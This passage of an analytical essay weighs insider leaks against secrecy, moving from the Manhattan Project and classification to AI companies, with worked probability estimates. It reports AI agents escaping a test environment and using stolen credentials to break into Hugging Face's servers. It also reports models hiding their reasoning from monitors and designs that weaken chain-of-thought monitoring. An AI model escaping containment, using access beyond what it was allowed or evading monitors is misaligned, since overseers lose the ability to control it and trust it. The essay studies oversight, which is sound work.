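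The scientists also shared interests. According to *Trust in Science*, they acted partly because they feared that a public debate would lead to "crippling restrictions" on their field. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes an earlier meeting at which Francis Black of Yale complained that safety precautions would reduce the number of research grants, and argued that cancer researchers should accept some risk. A vote can correct one person's unusual estimate but not a bias that most of the voters share.

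### Finding out who else has doubts

Staff can learn a lot from one another's opinions without making a binding decision. In an earlier example, an insider was 70% confident that a secret should come out, and the silence of nine frightened colleagues lowered this only to 66%. If the nine had instead answered an anonymous poll honestly, the insider's confidence would have fallen to 16% if three of them favoured release and risen to 97% if six did.

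An employer might worry that the second result would encourage a leak, but should also take it as a warning that the secrecy may be wrong. Six of the nine favouring release is about thirteen times as likely if the secrecy is wrong as if it is right. The poll would have to be limited to people who already know the secret, and in a very small team even anonymous answers may be easy to trace.

Since 1971, the US State Department's Dissent Channel has let employees send objections to senior officials, who are supposed to reply. It covers policy in general and isn't anonymous. In 2016, 51 diplomats used it to call for military strikes against the Syrian government, and in 2017 about a thousand employees signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban. Neither message changed the policy, and both reached the press. In July 2021, 23 staff at the embassy in Kabul used it to warn that the Afghan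 government could soon collapse, and it fell the following month.

These cases show that a channel can reveal how many people share a doubt, and that the doubters are sometimes right. They are a poor guide to how often dissent works, because the department keeps most messages confidential and the public mainly hears about those that leak. The number of signatures is also hard to interpret, since people who didn't sign may disagree with the message, never have seen it, or fear for their careers.

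A review panel can protect dissenters better if it accepts objections in confidence. In a group of five insiders, for example, each objector might submit a sealed objection, and the panel would open them only once it had three. Objectors would then learn if they were a majority, but a lone objector would stay unknown. If the panel examines the secret itself, however, its members learn it and add to N, as auditors do.

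### When any official can create a secret

Asking more people to approve a release can also delay it unnecessarily. In March 1946, months after the war ended, Tate wanted to publish 18 letters and articles that physicists had withheld, including two papers on the discovery of plutonium submitted in early 1941. According to *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024), Tate gave Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, a chance to stop publication.

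Condon disliked secrecy and had resigned from the Manhattan Project after six weeks because of its security rules. He agreed that further delay would be harmful, but he took three weeks to reply and suggested consulting Richard Tolman, who had led the project's declassification committee. Tolman thought the law didn't require Tate to consult anybody, but advised him to ask another official. None of them objected to the release, but each thought someone else should check it. Most of the papers appeared that April, partly because it was too late by then to stop some of them.

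Government classification works in a similar way on a large scale. One official can often make a document secret, but releasing it may require the consent of every agency whose information it contains. Hathaway reports in *Secrecy's End* (2021) that only 1,867 American officials had authority to classify new information, and that they made 58,501 such decisions in fiscal year 2017. But anyone with a clearance who reuses classified information in a new document may have to classify that document too. About four million people could do this, and they did it more than 49 million times that year.

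These are the latest figures because the office that collected them has since stopped publishing them. The annual number of these reuse decisions peaked at 95 million in 2012 and had fallen to about 50 million by 2015, which doesn't fit well with Hathaway's description of the system as growing faster than ever. The figures also don't show how many of the decisions were mistaken. A former head of the oversight office said that more than half of classified information shouldn't be classified, and a congressman cited estimates of 50% to 90%, but these are opinions rather than measurements.

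In the spoiler model, mistakes could accumulate. Suppose releasing a document would be beneficial (V\* = +1) and any one of five officials can classify it. Even if none of them is biased towards secrecy, there is a 58% chance that at least one will classify it. If three agencies must later agree to release it, there is only a 60% chance that they all will.

Real officials have reasons to favour secrecy. Hathaway, who worked at the Pentagon with a Top Secret clearance, knew of nobody who had been disciplined for classifying a document too highly, but classifying one too low could damage a career. Officials also had to decide in seconds, and busy colleagues were more likely to notice an email on the classified system, which was less cluttered. If such pressures make each official undervalue release by one standard deviation, the chance that at least one of the five classifies the document rises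 to 97%, and the chance that all three agencies later agree to release it falls to 12.5%.

People can easily disagree about what to keep secret when the rules are vague. Aftergood (2013) points out in *An Inquiry into the Dynamics of Government Secrecy* that the rules define "damage" to national security simply as harm. A 2004 Senate report, for example, blacked out the price of up to $17.50 that Iraqi agents had agreed to pay for an aluminium tube, then printed it nine pages later.

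Disclosure may have to wait until the officials who can block it have something to gain from it. According to Aftergood, a Senate committee recommended in 1976 that the government publish its total intelligence budget. The director of central intelligence released the figure for 1997 and 1998 but refused the next year, swearing that disclosure would damage national security. Regular publication began only in 2007, after the commission on the September 2001 attacks argued that publishing the figure would help the executive branch control its agencies.

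Overclassification also gives insiders less reason to defer. Suppose an insider judges correctly 70% of the time whether a secret is justified, and concludes that this one should be released. If 10% of the organisation's secrets are unjustified, the insider should be only 21% confident that this one is. If half are unjustified, the figure is 70%. Overclassification therefore makes it harder for insiders to recognise the secrets that deserve protection.

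Hathaway's main remedy is to declassify far more documents automatically. Current rules already set a date for secrecy to end, normally within ten years, but agencies often insist on reviewing documents first, which can take years. If documents became public on that date unless officials agreed to extend the secrecy, one cautious reviewer could no longer keep them hidden. The same rule would be dangerous for weapon designs, since a single missed review could release one. Congress has in effect exempted these by requiring a page-by-page check for nuclear information unless a document is highly unlikely to contain any.

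## How does the problem appear inside AI companies?

A single employee at an AI company can reveal a research method or a fact about risk just by talking, but leaking a model would be much harder. In the autumn of 2026, the main disputes were about information that staff had shared, or allegedly shared, with journalists and outside safety researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun giving outside evaluators access to their internal systems. This increases the number of people who could leak, but it may also give worried staff someone they are allowed to tell.

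### Weights, methods and facts about risk

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model without the company's permission and can train away its safeguards. Research methods are the techniques for building such models. A fact about risk might be that a model escaped from a test or that researchers can no longer follow its reasoning.

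| Secret | Who has it | What one person needs to release it | Can anyone undo the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Staff with access to the systems that store them | A way to copy a very large file out of the company | No, once somebody has downloaded a copy |
| Research methods | Researchers on the project, including some who have left | A conversation | No, but the secret matters less once rivals find the method themselves |
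| Facts about risk | Often a large part of the technical staff | A conversation, though documents are more convincing | No, but the company can correct or explain them |

A description of the method might fit in an email, but the weights have some protection because of their size. If they fill 2 terabytes and the company limits each person to sending out 10 gigabytes a day, copying them would take one person 200 days.

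RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights identified 38 ways to attack them. It recommended keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. In May 2025, Anthropic announced tighter security for its Claude Opus 4 model, including a two-person rule for access to the weights and limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding them. Neither document gave the number of employees who could access the weights, which is N in the leak formula.

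Outside checks have concentrated on areas other than the protection of model weights. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators begin with how companies monitor and restrict their own AI agents and whether models behave as intended, and lists weight protection among the areas to add later. For now, the public probably has to rely on the companies' own descriptions of how they protect weights.

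The value of release, V\*, also tends to differ between the three kinds of secret. Releasing the weights of a dangerous model could do enormous harm, and a leaked method could help less careful developers catch up. A fact about risk is more likely to be something the public ought to know. But one document can describe both a method and a risk, and an insider who wants to reveal the risk may not know how to leave out the method.

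### A leaked method that was also a warning

On 1 September 2026, *The Information*, a technology news site, reported on a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the concerns it had raised. Researchers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The article suggested that OpenAI was developing designs that would make this harder.

A month later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, they deny that they were the source of the article and write that they don't know who was. They add that the article undermined their efforts to get several companies to agree on limits to designs that nobody can monitor.

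The letter doesn't explain how the article did harm. News of a rival's successful technique may make other companies want to use it, or companies may negotiate less openly after a leak. If the source acted out of concern for safety, the leak would be a good example of the unilateralist's curse, since people with the same goal thought it did harm. But the source's motive is unknown, and the source may have seen a benefit in public scrutiny that the three researchers undervalued.

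### The dismissals at OpenAI

The dismissals followed an incident that OpenAI revealed in July 2026. A group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

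*The Wall Street Journal* first reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. According to Sinkewicz's summary of that report, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026), the three were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work depends on.

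The company defended its decision again on 9 October. It said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026), and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct by all three but did not disclose specific reasons. The company also did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

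The researchers give a different account of each case. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter calls the investigation unprecedented and says OpenAI was still developing its policies at the time.

Balesni had been discussing limits on hard-to-monitor designs with people at other companies. According to Korbak and colleagues, he coordinated this work with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

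Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes.

The public evidence doesn't show whose account is right. OpenAI hasn't given enough detail for anyone to check its claims, and the three researchers naturally want to defend their conduct. The letter also mentions rumours about a shared board-level memo, but the researchers say OpenAI never put that allegation to them.

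None of the three is a proven leaker. By their own account, Korbak and Balesni believed they were allowed to share what they did, and Wang's mistake revealed nothing to anyone outside. Even if OpenAI is right that they broke its rules, that wouldn't show that they knowingly released a secret because they disapproved of keeping it. The dismissals are therefore very weak evidence of how often insiders at AI companies leak for reasons of conscience, but they raise the question of how employees can know what counts as a leak.

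### Guessing where the line is

When the rules on sharing are unclear, each employee must decide alone what is allowed, and the most permissive interpretation determines what gets out. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that employees are estimating what the company permits instead of the value of release.

Suppose ten employees work with outside organisations, and each has a copy of a document that the company wouldn't want them to share. If sharing it is over the line by one standard deviation of their guesses, each employee has a 16% chance of thinking it is permissible, and there's an 82% chance that at least one does. A clearer rule that halved the spread of their guesses would lower these chances to 2.3% and 21%.

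Dismissals can also reduce sharing, but they do more harm because they discourage permitted sharing too. Suppose the rule stays vague, and fear of dismissal makes every employee stay another two standard deviations back from the line. The chance that at least one of the ten shares the forbidden document falls to 1.3%. But if investigators need a document that is one standard deviation on the permitted side of the line, each employee's chance of sharing it falls from 84% to 16%.

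The fall is especially serious if investigators depend on a single contact. One frightened employee would have only a 16% chance of passing on the permitted document, whereas with ten such employees the chance that at least one did would still be 82%.

Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They say that conduct the company considered normal one month appeared to be grounds for dismissal the next. OpenAI says its policies were already clear. Both claims could be partly true, since a policy may be clear about sending documents to a competitor but not about what to tell an investigator the company has invited.

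A company could also name somebody to approve doubtful cases in advance. That person might be wrong, but the outcome would no longer depend on the most permissive of ten guesses. This would also protect employees who got permission first. Balesni's account suggests that informal support isn't enough, because he understood that senior people backed his work and lost his job anyway.

Fear also makes it harder for any later dissenter to tell why colleagues are silent. Wang warned colleagues that if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups, they "could be next, without being told why".

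### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws now protect some disclosures by AI company staff, mostly to officials. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate or correct it. The law also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

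The whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who finds evidence of such a risk would have to rely on more general laws, such as the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. That act protects a person who gives a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law.

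Neither law protects an employee who gives a secret to a newspaper, or to an outside evaluator without the company's permission. But European Union law can protect employees who publicly disclose breaches of its AI Act, usually after official channels have failed, because the Act extends the Union's general whistleblower rules to reports of such breaches.

An employee who merely thinks a lawful secret should be public gets little help from any of them. For instance, if a company is legally developing a design that is harder to monitor, the employee may have no violation to report and may struggle to show a specific danger.

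### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators could take up some concerns that the law doesn't cover. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work with employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually on site. Charnock and colleagues date the first to March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic used to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In the second, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

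Longer arrangements followed in the autumn. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work with company equipment and can use internal tools.

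OpenAI announced its own programme a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour.

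Evaluators who learn a secret, like auditors, add to N, the number of people who could leak it. If each person has a 0.5% chance of leaking the secret in a given year, adding six evaluators to a group of 100 raises the yearly chance of a leak from 39% to 41%. If only 20 employees know the secret, adding six evaluators raises the chance from 9.5% to 12%.

The increase could be larger in practice, because evaluators differ from staff. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially. This makes their conclusions more trustworthy but removes one reason for keeping quiet. As outsiders, they also probably add more to the spread of opinion than six new employees would. But if an evaluator leaked, their organisation would probably lose its access to the company, and perhaps to other companies too.

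Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators working on site may come across sensitive information by accident. They suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them physically apart from unrelated work, limiting what they can take away, and requiring a cooling-off period before they take certain jobs. They also argue that on-site work can be safer than remote work because the company keeps the material under its own physical controls.

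Each additional organisation also gives thieves another place to attack. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026: attackers stole a key for using public models in one, and systematically probed its public infrastructure in the other. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive in either case. Neither incident was a leak made for reasons of conscience, but a company that counted only its own staff would have missed this kind of exposure.

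### Whom can a worried employee talk to?

Evaluators can reduce leaks if employees bring concerns to them instead of to journalists. Suppose ten employees object to a secret and each has a 5% chance of going to the press. The chance that at least one does is 40%. If evaluators satisfied half of the would-be leakers, that chance would fall to 22%. Six evaluators who each had a 0.5% chance of leaking would raise it to 25%. The evaluators would have to divert only about 6% of would-be leakers to offset the risk they added.

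Unlike an isolated insider, an evaluator can hear several employees in confidence, find out how many share a doubt, and compare what they say with internal records. Employees could then pool what they know without revealing to one another who had objected. If the evaluator already has access to the secret, these conversations don't spread it further.

OpenAI's rules make this difficult. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

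An employee who fears dismissal is unlikely to use a channel like that, because the employer would first have to learn that they had something to say. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The limits on assessors may prevent accidental disclosures of research methods, but they also make the assessors much less useful to dissenters.

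Evaluators also need to be able to publish what they learn. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, though it can require redactions. The first major test of this arrangement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

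METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe in general terms the evidence it had to leave out. An insider acting alone would find it hard to separate the facts about risk from the research method in this way. The report led to calls for regulation and to concern about how close companies were to automating AI research.

The disadvantage is that readers can't check the reasoning. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. An employee who disagreed with METR's interpretation might still think the public needed to see the evidence, and would again have to decide alone whether to leak it.

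A dissenter who isn't satisfied needs somewhere else to take their concerns before going to the press. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board or another oversight body, and to a government body if other measures have failed. They also want companies to have only a narrow right to redact, so that a company can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

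### The petition

Employees can also express concern openly without revealing secrets. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition published in July, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. It has 1,171 signatories from AI companies. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of them worked at OpenAI, and Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the petition made popular.

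An insider can use the petition like a staff poll. An OpenAI researcher who worries about the speed of development now knows that hundreds of colleagues share at least part of that worry. Before the petition, the researcher might have taken their silence for disagreement.

The petition is weaker evidence of dissent than its number of signatures suggests. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) reports in *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* that both companies publicly supported it. Signing a petition that your bosses have signed takes little courage, so the signatures don't show how many employees would object to something their bosses wanted.

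Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came out against this way of thinking on the same day, according to Huxiu, while Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed. They could disagree publicly because neither had to disclose anything confidential.

The main limit of petitions is that staff can't publicly debate whether a particular unreleased model is too dangerous without disclosing what it can do. They can still ask for slower development in general, so a petition helps an insider learn what colleagues think about the pace of AI, but it offers little help in judging whether any given secret should come out.

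### Doubts about unreleased models

By November, employees were also telling a journalist about those models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, but others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

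Several employees said they feared executives would put profits before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost.

The article's two dozen sources gave similar accounts, which looks more like a shared grievance than one eccentric insider overruling everybody else. But a journalist looking for worried employees will find more of them than a random sample would contain, and the article doesn't give the share of staff who agree. Some of the sources may also have been outside the companies or had permission to talk, so it isn't certain how many were leaking.

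The sources also seem to have been selective. They described the state of the debate and some general behaviour, such as models hiding their reasoning from monitors. The article contains no weights or instructions for building such a model. If employees can convey a danger at this level of detail, they can warn the public while revealing relatively little to competitors, although even the news that a much stronger model exists may encourage those competitors.

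The companies are debating whether to keep their most powerful models for internal use. Outsiders then couldn't test the models themselves and would depend more on insiders for facts about risk, so disclosing those facts would become more valuable. But the weights would also be more dangerous in the wrong hands.

An employee might even release model weights for reasons of conscience. If they feared that one or two companies would have a monopoly on the strongest AI, they could reason as Theodore Hall did about the atomic bomb and sincerely think that giving everyone the model was safer. There is no public example of this at Anthropic or OpenAI.

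### Which claims have data behind them?

METR found problems that Anthropic had missed in its first three weeks at the company, which is evidence that outside evaluators can do this. The counts of people who signed the petition are also reliable. But no one has published a measurement of p, the chance that a given insider leaks, for any AI company. The claim that the dismissals have frightened OpenAI's staff rests on what the three researchers and their supporters say. We can only guess whether embedded evaluators prevent more leaks than they cause, because the programmes are just weeks old.

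The historical leak rates are a poor substitute. If twelve of Mills's sources were current employees and the two companies had 10,000 employees between them, then 1,200 people per million would have talked to a reporter for a single article. That is about 300 times the yearly rate Grimes calculated from the PRISM surveillance leak, and five times his rate for the FBI laboratory.

The comparison is very rough, since both starting numbers are assumptions and it begins with a story that was published, as Grimes's cases did. It still suggests that facts about risk can leak far more easily than a rate based on government secrets would predict. It is much weaker evidence about whether the weights would leak, because an employee who tells a reporter about a concern may be horrified by the idea of leaking them.
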